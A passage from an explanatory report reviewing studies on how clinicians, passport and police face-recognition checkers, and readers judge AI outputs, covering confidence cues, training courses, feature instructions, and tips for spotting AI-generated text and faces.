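| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +20.2 points | −5 points | +7.6 | −2.5 |

At 90% accuracy, the cues would do more harm than good if they lowered scores on correct recommendations by more than about 1.9 points. There is reason to expect a better result, because an orange or green light on a correct recommendation may reassure a physician who would otherwise have rejected it, which a warning can't do. But a correct recommendation can also get a red light, and the headline figure would not include the resulting harm.

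The errors may also have been easier for the lights to flag than those that occur in practice, because the researchers planted them. A language model may detect an altered diagnosis fairly easily, but it would probably be worse at detecting a mistake that it would have made itself. GPT-5.1 both supplied the recommendations and helped to rate them, and models from other companies may miss some of the same errors. If all three models gave a wrong recommendation a high confidence rating, the physician would see a green light next to it, which might be worse than seeing no light.

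The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues either, because one group saw both and the other saw neither. Separating them would take two more groups, one shown only the accuracy statement and one shown only the lights. The lights seem likelier to account for most of the effect, since the statement was identical for right and wrong recommendations. But Vicente and Matute's students followed fewer wrong labels after reading a single figure for the AI's accuracy, so the statement may have contributed too. The cues may also depend on each other, since a rating of 80% looks high until the reader learns that ChatGPT is right 95% of the time.

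The researchers also planned to examine whether the benefit depended on the physicians' experience, but seventy-two people are too few for this. Judging by the interval for the average effect, and assuming equal numbers of more and less experienced physicians, the trial could reliably detect a difference in benefit between the two groups only if it was at least about 18 points, more than twice the average benefit.

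### A lecture followed by practice

Medical schools could teach these skills before students see patients. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot exercise with 185 second-year students. The students attended a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, then worked through a diagnostic case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

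Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who had done worst before using the AI gained the most. The chatbot may have filled gaps in their knowledge, but they also had the most room to improve, and some might have done better on a second attempt without help.

Students whose answers got worse and students whose answers improved both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not appear to distinguish helpful from harmful influence reliably. The ratings are weak evidence for this, since a student who changed her ranking because of the chatbot should report a strong influence whether the change was good or bad. To find out whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the AI had made their answers better.

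Every student attended the lecture, so the pilot, like the Lahore trials, had no untrained group for comparison. Twenty-six students ended up with a worse answer after using AI, even though they had just heard about its limitations. The pilot can't show whether more would have done so without the lecture. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework with practice cases and teacher-led discussion, which is sensible but goes beyond what they tested.

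### Randomising the course

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to an AI literacy course or no course and then compared how they handled right and wrong advice. The closest study of clinicians is Rezazade Mehrizi's, in which some radiologists watched videos and others watched none, but a video is much less training than 20 hours of teaching.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI literacy training outside medicine. Participants in the training group used LLMimic, an exercise in which they role-played a language model being trained. These 141 people reported higher AI literacy than the 133 who did a control activity (55.2 against 51.4 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations). They were also less likely to describe finding information as an appropriate use of AI (44.4% against 50.5%). Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

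This at least shows that training can change what people report about their own understanding, but that is far from showing that it helps them catch a wrong diagnosis. The physicians in Qazi's trial had presumably also gained AI literacy, and their scores still fell when the advice was wrong.

A trial of the course itself would not be hard to arrange. A hospital with more applicants than places could draw lots for who takes the course now and who takes it in three months, then test everyone before the later group begins. The test would include both right and wrong chatbot recommendations. Researchers would report the effect of training on each kind separately. They would also report how often physicians consulted the chatbot, since the course might improve physicians' judgement of its answers but also lead them to consult it more often.

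Such a trial would have to be larger than any of those in Lahore. If scores varied as much as in the 2025 trial, repeating its design with 44 trained and 44 untrained physicians would reliably detect a benefit only if training removed at least 11 or 12 of the 14 points of harm from wrong advice. Detecting a course that halved the harm would take roughly 240 physicians. A trial that gave each physician both kinds of advice might need fewer, because it would compare physicians with themselves.

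Researchers could also vary the content of the course. The sepsis paper that summarises the biased-model study recommends exercises with deliberately wrong AI advice, forming an independent judgement first, and pausing when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. The spacecraft experiments give some reason to expect that practising with failures helps more than being told about them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups courses of the same length, with planted errors in only one group's practice cases.

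## Officers who check face recognition matches

When somebody applies for a passport, face recognition software can search existing passport photographs for the same face under another name. It returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, and a human checker decides whether any of them is the applicant. Police run similar searches to identify a suspect from a CCTV image. The list contains faces even if the person being searched for isn't in the database, so the checker has to be willing to reject all of them.

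*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* explains that the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), an international body that writes guidelines for this work, distinguishes between two kinds of checker. Facial examiners are expert practitioners who may give expert evidence. Facial reviewers are a more varied group of operators who typically make quick comparisons in large numbers, often as one part of another job. In one experiment, both groups did the same task.

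### Eight faces in 18 seconds

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested staff of the Australian Passport Office. Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adults, this photograph was taken nearly ten years earlier on average. The researchers also shuffled the order of the faces. Participants judged 180 lists and had at most 18 seconds for each.

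| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who used the system at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 lists of face recognition matches a day but were no more accurate than untrained people. An officer who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without finding any applicants.

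The examiners were right more often on both kinds of list, by about 25 points when the applicant was absent and 18 points when the applicant was present. They wrongly answered "not there" as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong face less often. White and colleagues suggest that the examiners may be skilled at noticing differences between faces. Because there were only seven examiners, their true advantage over the officers could be anywhere from about 7 to 35 points, though other studies have also found examiners to be more accurate than novices.

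The software predates deep learning, so its error rates are out of date. The researchers estimated the accuracy of the whole system by halving the software's score on a standard test. This is too rough, because the human error rate combines missed applicants with false alarms. The chance of detecting a duplicate is the chance that the software puts the right face on the list multiplied by the chance that the officer then picks it.

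A longer list is more likely to include the right face, but it can make officers less likely to pick it. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners made fewer correct identifications and more false alarms as lists grew from 10 to 50 to 100 faces. In an invented example, a list of eight faces includes the right one 90% of the time and officers pick it in 60% of those cases, so they detect 54% of duplicates. A list of 50 includes the right face 96% of the time, but if officers pick it in only 50% of those cases, they detect 48%. Before the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Michigan police considered a list of 243 images, and the examiner chose the ninth.

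Real passport work also has far fewer matches than the experiment. If one application in 400 is fraudulent, an officer who checks 60 lists a day will see a fraudulent one about every seven working days. Laboratory studies suggest that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, so the officers may do worse at work than in the test.

### Why the examiners did better

Selection could explain the whole gap. Individual scores in the experiment ranged from 20% to 85%, and other research shows that such differences persist across tests. If the passport officers' scores followed a bell curve, the best fifth would average about 70%, which is what the examiners scored. The passport office had no formal selection test, but people who were good at comparing faces may have chosen to become examiners or to stay in the role. Some agencies now look for "super-recognisers",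 people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, although *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* cautions that nobody has settled how much better than average they are.

Length of service did not predict accuracy among either the officers, who had worked there for 8.2 years on average, or the examiners, who had averaged 4.3. In some of the medical imaging studies, by contrast, experienced clinicians resisted wrong advice better. This may be because radiologists can eventually learn from a biopsy that they were wrong, while passport officers may never find out that they overlooked a duplicate.

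Examiners have more opportunities to learn from mistakes, because they work with other specialists and receive mentoring. In laboratory studies, feedback and working in pairs improved face matching. Feedback and teamwork could therefore make examiners better even if they started with ordinary ability.

They also spend more of the day comparing faces and usually take longer over each comparison. Other studies found that their advantage is clearest when they have more time, so the 18-second limit may have understated it. The limit probably mattered less to the untrained group. In White and colleagues' first experiment, 36 students had no time limit per list but took only about ten seconds on average and were right about 42% of the time.

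White and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations, since the examiners differed from the officers in all these ways. The effect of formal training is easier to isolate because researchers can test people before and after a course.

### Testing the professional courses

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses for staff in policing, passport offices, border control and similar work. All taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison. Fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult, and only two referred to research on error rates. FISWG's training guidelines, which agencies around the world accept as best practice, cite no research showing that the recommended training works.

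The researchers then tested four of the courses. Before and after their training, trainees and comparison groups decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The comparison groups for the first three courses took unrelated training, such as a course on workplace safety. The group for the fourth took face-matching material that had already proved ineffective.

| Course | Trainees | Result compared with the other group |
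|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, 1 hour each | 60 students | No gain on any of three tests |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 staff of an Australian agency | No gain on any of three tests |
| Three days, face to face | 32 UK police officers and civilian staff | Gain on an easy matching test, none on a test based on casework |

The evidence against the short courses is fairly strong. Towler and colleagues calculated that the results of the half-day course were 5 to 14 times more likely if it had no effect than if it improved accuracy. The trainees had worked in face comparison for an average of seven years, and about half had taken an earlier course, but those without previous training did not improve either. Nevertheless, 93% of the trainees believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of the comparison group, so their feedback was a poor measure of its effect.

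The three-day course taught the slow, systematic method that examiners use. Trainees improved on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses good photographs taken on the same day, and on another test that included upside-down faces. Both results only just reached statistical significance. The casework test paired mugshots with poorer images, such as CCTV stills, which the trainees would have to judge in their jobs. Trainees scored 72% on this test after the course, and untrained students scored 71%. The poorer images may not have contained enough detail for the method to work.

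Unlike the Lahore trials of physicians, these tests compared people who took a course with people who did not. However, only the tests of the online courses assigned people at random. The test of the half-day course compared government staff with online workers, and the test of the three-day course compared police staff with students. The before-and-after design reduces the problem of comparing different kinds of people but doesn't remove it. None of the tests used candidate lists or gave participants an algorithm's answer, so they measure whether training improves the underlying judgement, not whether it helps people use the software.

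The results make it less likely that ordinary courses explain the examiners' advantage. Towler and colleagues did not test the longer training and mentoring that examiners receive, so these could still explain it.

### Telling people which features to compare

A general instruction to compare faces feature by feature had no effect in Megreya (2018), *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching*. Telling people to judge the face as a whole made them faster but less accurate.

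More specific instructions can help, depending on the feature. Megreya and Bindemann (2018), in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, had 60 students in Qatar judge pairs of faces, then told them to base their decisions on one feature and gave them new pairs. On Arab faces, the students' accuracy changed as follows:

| Feature named in the instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
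| Eyebrows | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Eyes | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| Ears | 82.8% | 74.8% |

The eyebrow group's gain and the ear group's loss were significant, but the eye group's loss was not. No instruction helped with Caucasian faces, on which accuracy fell from 74.9% to 69.7% across the three groups. In a second experiment, the accuracy of 32 students rose from 77.1% to 86.4% after the eyebrow instruction. Practice may have contributed to this gain because everyone received the same instruction, although practice did not improve the eye and ear groups in the first experiment.

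In the second experiment, accuracy improved only on pairs that showed the same person, rising from 67.6% to 85.7%. Students were no better at noticing that two faces belonged to different people. The eyebrow instruction might therefore help a passport officer find a duplicate application, but it would do little to help a border guard catch someone using another person's passport.

*Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021) tested a short course that taught novices to concentrate on ears and on marks such as scars and moles. In earlier research, examiners rated the similarity of 11 facial features, and their ratings of ears and marks best predicted whether two photographs showed the same person. Novices undervalued these features. The course improved accuracy by 6%, almost half of the examiners' advantage over novices, according to *Masked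 face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* (Carragher, Towler and colleagues, 2022). Carragher and colleagues' own version took less than two minutes and improved the matching of faces in surgical masks by about 5%.

Differences between the photographs may explain why instructions about ears helped in one study and hurt in the other. Megreya and Bindemann cropped their images, which could have changed the outline of the ears, and they told students to decide from a single feature. They also note that the most useful features may vary between sets of faces. A guideline that names the right features for one agency's photographs could therefore reduce accuracy on another's.

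Two minutes of specific advice apparently improved face matching more than half a day of training in anatomy and general method. UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021) reports that several organisations were looking to adopt the training on ears and facial marks. The 2021 experiment tested novices, so it doesn't show whether reviewers who compare faces every day would gain as much.

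### When the software says "same person"

Some systems, such as airport e-gates, compare one face with one photograph and give a verdict. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how such verdicts affect people. The analysis covered 343 volunteers, who each judged 12 pairs of faces. Some saw no verdict, while others saw "same person" or "different people" next to each pair, supposedly from a computer or from another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

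| Label | Said "same" when the faces matched | Said "same" when they differed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible effects. Let H be the share of matching pairs that people call "same", F the share of differing pairs that they call "same", and z the function that converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Then

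d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The first measure, d′, is higher when people are better at telling matching pairs from differing ones. The second, c, is lower when they are more willing to say "same" regardless of the pair. The values of c differed clearly between the two labels (0.05 for "same person" and 0.27 for "different people"), but the values of d′ were similar (1.24 and 1.38, with overlapping intervals). The researchers conclude that the labels changed how much similarity people required before saying "same", without making them worse at seeing it. If so, telling officers to look more carefully may not address the problem.

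Verdicts from a computer and from a person had almost the same effect. Compared with the "different people" label, the "same person" label raised false matches by 8.7 points when it supposedly came from a computer and by 8.3 points when it came from a person. The Lahore trial of wrong chatbot advice lacked a similar comparison. The similar effects add to the doubt about whether "automation bias" is the right name for such errors.

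The software seems to influence people more as the task gets harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people's judgements moved further towards the algorithm's when the faces were masked.

A more recent experiment used a realistic error rate. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, correctly told 129 people that a simulated system was right on 92.3% of face pairs. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's 92.3%. The improvement was largest when they had only two seconds.

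People's final answers were 78.9% accurate overall. Because each pair had only two possible answers, they must have rejected roughly 15% of the system's correct answers if they caught none of its errors, and roughly 23% if they caught all of them. They caught only some, and on the pairs that the system got wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones.

Everyone read the accuracy figure and made their own judgement before seeing the system's answer, so the experiment can't show whether either step helped. The faces had disappeared by the time the answer arrived, so people couldn't check it against the photographs.

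Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, describe the same pattern in their earlier work, where people overturned a system's correct decisions and failed to correct its errors. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, the system made no errors, but no participant scored as high.

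### Guidance for police and border staff

In its guidelines, the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a body of police chiefs, calls human review "arguably the most important" step in a face recognition search, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025). It tells reviewers to examine the similarities and differences between the faces in detail. This resembles the general instruction that had no effect in Megreya's experiment, though his participants were not trained reviewers. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that many agencies don't require face recognition users to have any training in comparing faces, and that few users have it.

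The Italian police system returns 50 faces, each with a similarity percentage calculated by the software, and officers are sometimes told to ignore the percentages. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. They gave 180 untrained people lists like these without percentages, with percentages, or with percentages and an instruction to ignore them.

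Telling people to ignore the percentages made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Averaged over the three screen layouts, people were right about 58% of the time when shown percentages and 59% when told to ignore them, with a margin of roughly 8 points either way. The percentages had no significant effect, so there may have been little for the instruction to correct. When faces appeared one at a time, people given the instruction opened far more side-by-side comparisons (about 47, against 27 without it) but were no more accurate. Layout mattered more, with participants right 67% of the time when they saw a grid of faces and 57% when they saw one face at a time.

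In an earlier experiment, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants also followed the software's on-screen verdicts even after the researchers told them not to, according to Hua and colleagues' summary. They were generally more accurate when the system gave no verdict than when it gave a wrong one. Hiding the verdict until the officer has decided may therefore work better than asking the officer to disregard it, but neither experiment compared the two approaches.

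FISWG's list of facial features has more support than its training guidelines do. *Forensic Facial Comparison*, a review from 2021, describes comparisons based on the list as validated under the conditions studied, but calls for many more studies, including on women's faces and disguises. The review supports using the list in forensic comparison, but it doesn't show that giving a passport officer the list would make her more accurate in an 18-second check.

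The EU requires two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification separately. This guidance is more promising, because combining independent judgements has improved face matching in experiments. If each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. They will also jointly confirm fewer true matches, 64% if each confirms 80%. Two people comparing the same very similar faces will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real reduction in false matches would be smaller. Howard and colleagues' results also suggest that the second verifier should not see the first one's answer, since a human verdict swayed volunteers as much as a computer's.

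None of these studies randomly assigned working officers to receive official guidance or go without it, then measured how accurately they judged the software's right and wrong matches. An agency could run such a test by inserting known matches and known lookalikes into ordinary work, which would also provide the feedback that reviewers usually lack. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that reviewers' ability to detect false matches depends on the algorithm and its security settings, so the agency might have to repeat the test after changing its software.

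## Tips and short training for spotting AI-generated text and faces

Social media users may have to judge whether an AI made the face on a fake account, whereas passport officers compare photographs of real people. Teachers and editors have to make the same judgement about essays and articles. Knowing whether an AI wrote an article does not establish whether it is accurate, so a person who is good at spotting AI text may still be bad at checking its claims.

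A reader can miss AI-generated text or wrongly accuse a human author of using AI, which may be the more serious mistake if the author is a student. Tips that only make readers more suspicious help them catch more AI-generated text but also lead to more false accusations.

### Short lessons for lay readers

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) first tested 780 untrained online workers. Each read five passages of a little over 100 words from stories, local news or recipes, and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 49.9% when it was its successor, GPT-3. Both models are older than ChatGPT, so these figures are out of date, but the comparison of training methods that followed is still instructive.

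Another 1,170 workers did the GPT-3 task after one of three short lessons:

- Written instructions recommended looking for repetition and factual errors, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- Annotated examples gave three practice passages. After each guess, the worker saw the right answer and an explanation.
- Paired comparisons put each practice passage beside one from the other source with the same opening, and the worker had to pick out the machine's.

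| Lesson | Correct | AI passages recognised | Human passages wrongly called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Written instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% |
| Annotated examples | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Paired comparisons | 53% | 50% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the published share of "human" answers, assuming equal numbers of human and AI passages. The paired comparisons mostly made people more suspicious. People recognised about 15 percentage points more of the AI passages but also mistook about 11 points more of the human ones for AI. The annotated examples had a better balance between correct detections and false alarms, and only they produced a statistically significant overall improvement, though it was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately.

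Untrained workers had often underestimated AI. One wrote that it "has terrible grammer", and others thought that only a person could describe a pirate who wanted to be at home with his family. After seeing examples, workers referred to the content of a passage about twice as often when explaining their answers. They also became more confident, with the share of "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to 65%, but their accuracy rose by only five points. Clark and colleagues recruited the trained workers separately, for a repeat of the first study, instead of assigning everyone at random, so small differences between the samples could account for some of that gain.

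### People who write with language models

Some people who had received no lesson did much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers through a freelancing site. Four of them never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. In a first round of 60 articles, these four recognised 57% of the AI-generated ones and wrongly labelled about 52% of the human-written ones as AI-generated, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

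The other five often used language models for editing, copywriting or similar work. They judged 300 non-fiction articles in five rounds. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI wrote the other half to the same titles and subtitles. Nobody told the five which answers were wrong. The table gives their average individual result and the mistakes that remained when a majority vote decided each answer.

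| Source of the AI articles | AI articles recognised | Human articles wrongly called AI | Majority vote's mistakes, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 1 |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known signs | 74% | 7% | 0 |

The majority vote missed one of the 150 AI articles and labelled none of the 150 human-written articles as AI. With a sample of that size, the true rate of wrongly labelling human writing as AI could still be as high as about 2%.

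The five readers whom Russell and colleagues call experts explained every decision. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, often citing words that language models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including lists of exactly three things and the pattern "not only … but also". They also pointed to grammar and punctuation, a lack of originality, and quotations in which every speaker sounded like the article. The inexperienced readers looked at vocabulary too, but they treated any fancy word as suspicious and took a neutral tone as a sign of AI.

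Paraphrasing the AI-generated articles cut the detection rate of Binoculars, a free software detector, from 100% to 60%, but the experts did as well as before. Their explanations mentioned AI vocabulary more often for the paraphrased articles than for the originals (88% against 70%), so paraphrasing had evidently not removed the words they were looking for.

### Experience, selection or pooled votes

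Pooling can explain why the vote was nearly perfect when the individual experts were not. The average expert was right about 91% of the time over all 300 articles. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, at least three of them will be right 99.1% of the time. One expert recognised only 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of those in the final round, because he or she took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The vote hid these errors because the other four experts outvoted this person.

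Pooling does not explain why the individual experts were so much better than the inexperienced readers. Five people who are each right 52% or 53% of the time would reach only about 55% by majority vote.

Selection could explain part of that gap. The researchers began with five people of mixed backgrounds, found that the one who edited AI text every day was almost perfect, and looked for four more like that person. All four did well on the same articles, so the first result was probably not a fluke. But people who edit for a living may read more closely than others, whatever tools they use. Experience with language models is the most natural explanation, since the experts knew which words the models overused, and close reading alone wouldn't teach them that. Settling the question would take an experiment that assigned some people to write with a language model for several months and others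 to write without one.

It is unclear whether written guidance can pass on such knowledge. Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list their clues and compiled them into a guidebook, but they tested it on language models, not on inexperienced readers. With the guidebook, GPT-4o recognised 76% of AI articles, up from 71%, but its false positive rate rose from 6.7% to 8.7%. OpenAI's o1 recognised fewer AI articles with the guidebook and produced almost no false positives. These opposite effects make it hard to predict how the guidebook would affect people.

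### Five minutes of training on faces

Lessons on spotting AI-generated faces usually point out visible flaws. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave a five-minute lesson to super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising real faces, and to people of typical ability. Participants saw six faces made by the face generator StyleGAN3, each with a comment on its flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then practised on ten faces with feedback and looked at the flawed examples again.

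In one experiment, participants saw a single face and had up to ten seconds to say whether it was real. In another, they saw a real face beside an AI-generated one and had to pick the AI's. Each cell gives the result without training, then with it:

| Group | AI faces called artificial | Real faces called artificial (approximate) | Correct choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 37% → 36% | 54% → 64% |
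| Typical participants | 31% → 51% | 46% → 49% | 42% → 48% |

The figures for real faces are estimates based on the paper's averages of *d′* (how well people tell real and AI-generated faces apart) and *c* (which answer they tend to favour). Howard and colleagues used the same measures for face matching.

Before training, both groups tended to answer "real" (*c* was 0.32 for super-recognisers and 0.34 for typical participants). Afterwards *c* was almost zero in both, so the training removed this bias without creating one towards "AI". Super-recognisers clearly improved, identifying many more of the AI faces while mislabelling about as many real ones as before.

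The lesson helped typical participants less than the rise from 31% to 51% suggests. After it, they called about half of the AI faces artificial, but also about half of the real ones, which is no better than chance. Untrained people did worse than chance because the AI faces looked more real to them than the photographs did. Typical participants without training picked the right face from 42% of pairs, so if they had reversed their choices they would have scored 58%, ten points more than the trained group. Reversing choices would fail with a worse generator.

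The experiment also bears on whether guidance helps skilled people more than others. In the single-face task, *d′* rose by 0.71 among super-recognisers and by about 0.56 among typical participants. (The paper prints the trained typical group's value as −0.066, but its test results fit only +0.066.) The difference of 0.16 has a margin of about 0.27 either way, so the lesson may have helped super-recognisers considerably more, or slightly less. Gray and colleagues had expected the lesson to help super-recognisers less if they already noticed the flaws. Since the benefit was at least similar, they infer that super-recognisers rely on something else and that the lesson added a second set of clues.

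Super-recognisers have a talent, not professional training, so they are only a rough stand-in for expert practitioners. Gray and colleagues also recruited the trained and untrained groups separately. Trained people took nearly twice as long over each single face (among super-recognisers, 4.3 seconds against 2.2 for the untrained group), so some of the improvement may have come from looking longer. Super-recognisers' accuracy rose by more than ten points on 55 of the 80 AI faces, so the effect wasn't confined to a few badly drawn ones.

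### Wikipedia's field guide

*Signs of AI writing*, by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, lists the signs that volunteers notice when they look for AI text on Wikipedia. The group has tracked such text since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. The guide is an advice page, not official policy, and illustrates each sign with real passages from the encyclopedia. For example, chatbots tend to inflate a subject's importance, such as by describing the founding of a statistics office as "a pivotal moment".

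Wikipedia's editors ask readers to look for several signs together, since language models learned to write from people and many people use the same phrases. The version quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) added that nobody was "taking your em-dashes away". Wikipedia allows quick deletion of pages that are unmistakably AI-generated, but only on the basis of the most objective signs. The editors also ask people not to just remove the signs, because that can leave more serious problems in place and make them harder to find.

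One correction concerned false accusations. A June 2026 copy of the guide cited Russell and colleagues' finding that heavy users of language models are right about 90% of the time, and concluded that an expert who tags ten pages as AI-generated has "probably made one false positive". This doesn't follow. The number of false accusations depends on how many of the pages are AI-generated in the first place. If that share is π, and an editor recognises a share H of AI pages and wrongly accuses a share F of human ones, then the share of accusations that are false is

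F(1 − π) / [F(1 − π) + Hπ].

By October 2026 the editors had dropped the claim and gave the two rates separately, as 90% for H and 3.3% for F. With those rates, the expected number of innocent pages among ten tagged ones varies widely:

| Share of pages that are AI-generated | False accusations among ten tagged pages |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 6.4 |

An editor who checks only suspicious new drafts may be near the top of this table, but one who applies the same standards to long-standing articles may be near the bottom and could be wrong about most of the pages she tags.

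The guide's accuracy figures describe how well people detect AI text in general, so they can't show how much reading the guide helps. The nearest comparison among people is Clark and colleagues' written instructions, which raised accuracy by two points. The guide could plausibly do much better, because those instructions were short and general, while the guide has hundreds of examples from the setting where editors use it. Researchers could test this with Wikipedia's archive, which contains many passages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly all of which must be human work. They could mix these with passages known to come from chatbots, have half of a group of new editors read the guide, and count how often each half mistakes human text for AI text and AI text for human text. The old passages would make the test slightly too easy, because people have since picked up some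 of the chatbots' habits.

### How lists of cues go out of date

The guide's vocabulary section dates its own entries. ChatGPT was notorious for "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, but used it less later that year and far less in 2025. The editors therefore list overused words by period:

| Period | Examples of overused words | Words from the first list that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 (GPT-4) | delve, tapestry, testament, pivotal, vibrant | 19 |
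| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 (GPT-4o) | fostering, showcasing, pivotal, vibrant | 7 |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 (GPT-5) | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting | 1 |
| From mid-2026 (GPT-6) | quietly, steady, dependable, practical | 0 |

These lists come from editors' observations and some published research, and the periods overlap. Even so, someone who memorised the first list in 2024 would now be looking for words that the newest models no longer use especially often. In October 2026, the most common signs in new AI text on Wikipedia included leftover formatting code, disclaimers about which sources were available, and vague statements that a person was "associated with" something, but not vocabulary.

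A tip about dashes could mislead a reader in either direction, depending on the model and the kind of writing. Russell and colleagues' experts thought AI text typically avoided dashes, and one took an article's dashes and brackets as evidence of a human author. By August 2026, however, Pew Research Center was describing heavy use of em dashes as a mark of AI text. The two may disagree partly because the experts were comparing AI text with professional journalism, where dashes are common. The Wikipedia editors report that GPT-6 writes short sentences and uses more full stops and commas.

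Counts from the web fit this picture. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) drew on 490,000 English-language texts. An accompanying chart, *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, gives these rates per 10,000 words:

| | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words typical of AI | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |

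Pew's 27 words include all 19 from the editors' GPT-4 list, in one form or another. Their frequency doubled within a year and then levelled off, while em dashes only began to spread in 2025. The counts mix human and AI writing, so they don't directly measure how the models write.

They also show why a sign that is obvious across half a million texts can be nearly useless for judging one. A 500-word page contains about 0.5 em dashes on average at the 2026 rate, up from 0.3 at the 2023 rate. One or two dashes on a page are therefore very weak evidence of who wrote it.

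The more common a cue is in AI text relative to human text, the more informative it is. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI-generated pages and 5% of human ones, a ratio of 12 to 1. If a new model uses it in only 15% of pages and human writers now use it in 10%, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. A reader who keeps using an old list of cues will then miss more AI text and wrongly accuse more human writers. The Wikipedia editors cite research suggesting that people's speech and writing are becoming more like the models'.

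Knowing one model's habits may not help in spotting text from another, even when both models are current. The expert who relied most on AI vocabulary had never used Claude. This expert recognised 97% of GPT-4o's articles and mistook no human-written ones for AI-generated, but in the round with Claude's articles recognised 80% and mistook 30% of the human-written ones for AI-generated.

Publishing a list of clues can also make it less useful sooner, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid what it lists. Russell and colleagues did this with their experts' guidebook in the last round. The experts' vote stayed accurate, but GPTZero, a commercial detector, detected only 47% of these articles, compared with 77% of ordinary o1-pro articles. When experts explained their correct identifications, they also mentioned vocabulary less often (42% against 57%), so they had to rely on subtler clues that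 are harder to list.

Lessons about faces also go out of date. Super-recognisers could detect StyleGAN2 faces without training in earlier research, but were at chance with StyleGAN3 faces. Gray and colleagues also describe two studies of morphs, which blend two people's photographs into one. Training improved detection when the images still had blurred hair and jawlines, but not when researchers had removed the blurring. Chatbots now make portraits too, using different methods from StyleGAN's. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of familiar faces from photographs. Lessons on the teeth and hairlines in StyleGAN faces may not help people detect these pictures.

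## Research guidelines for checking a language model's answers

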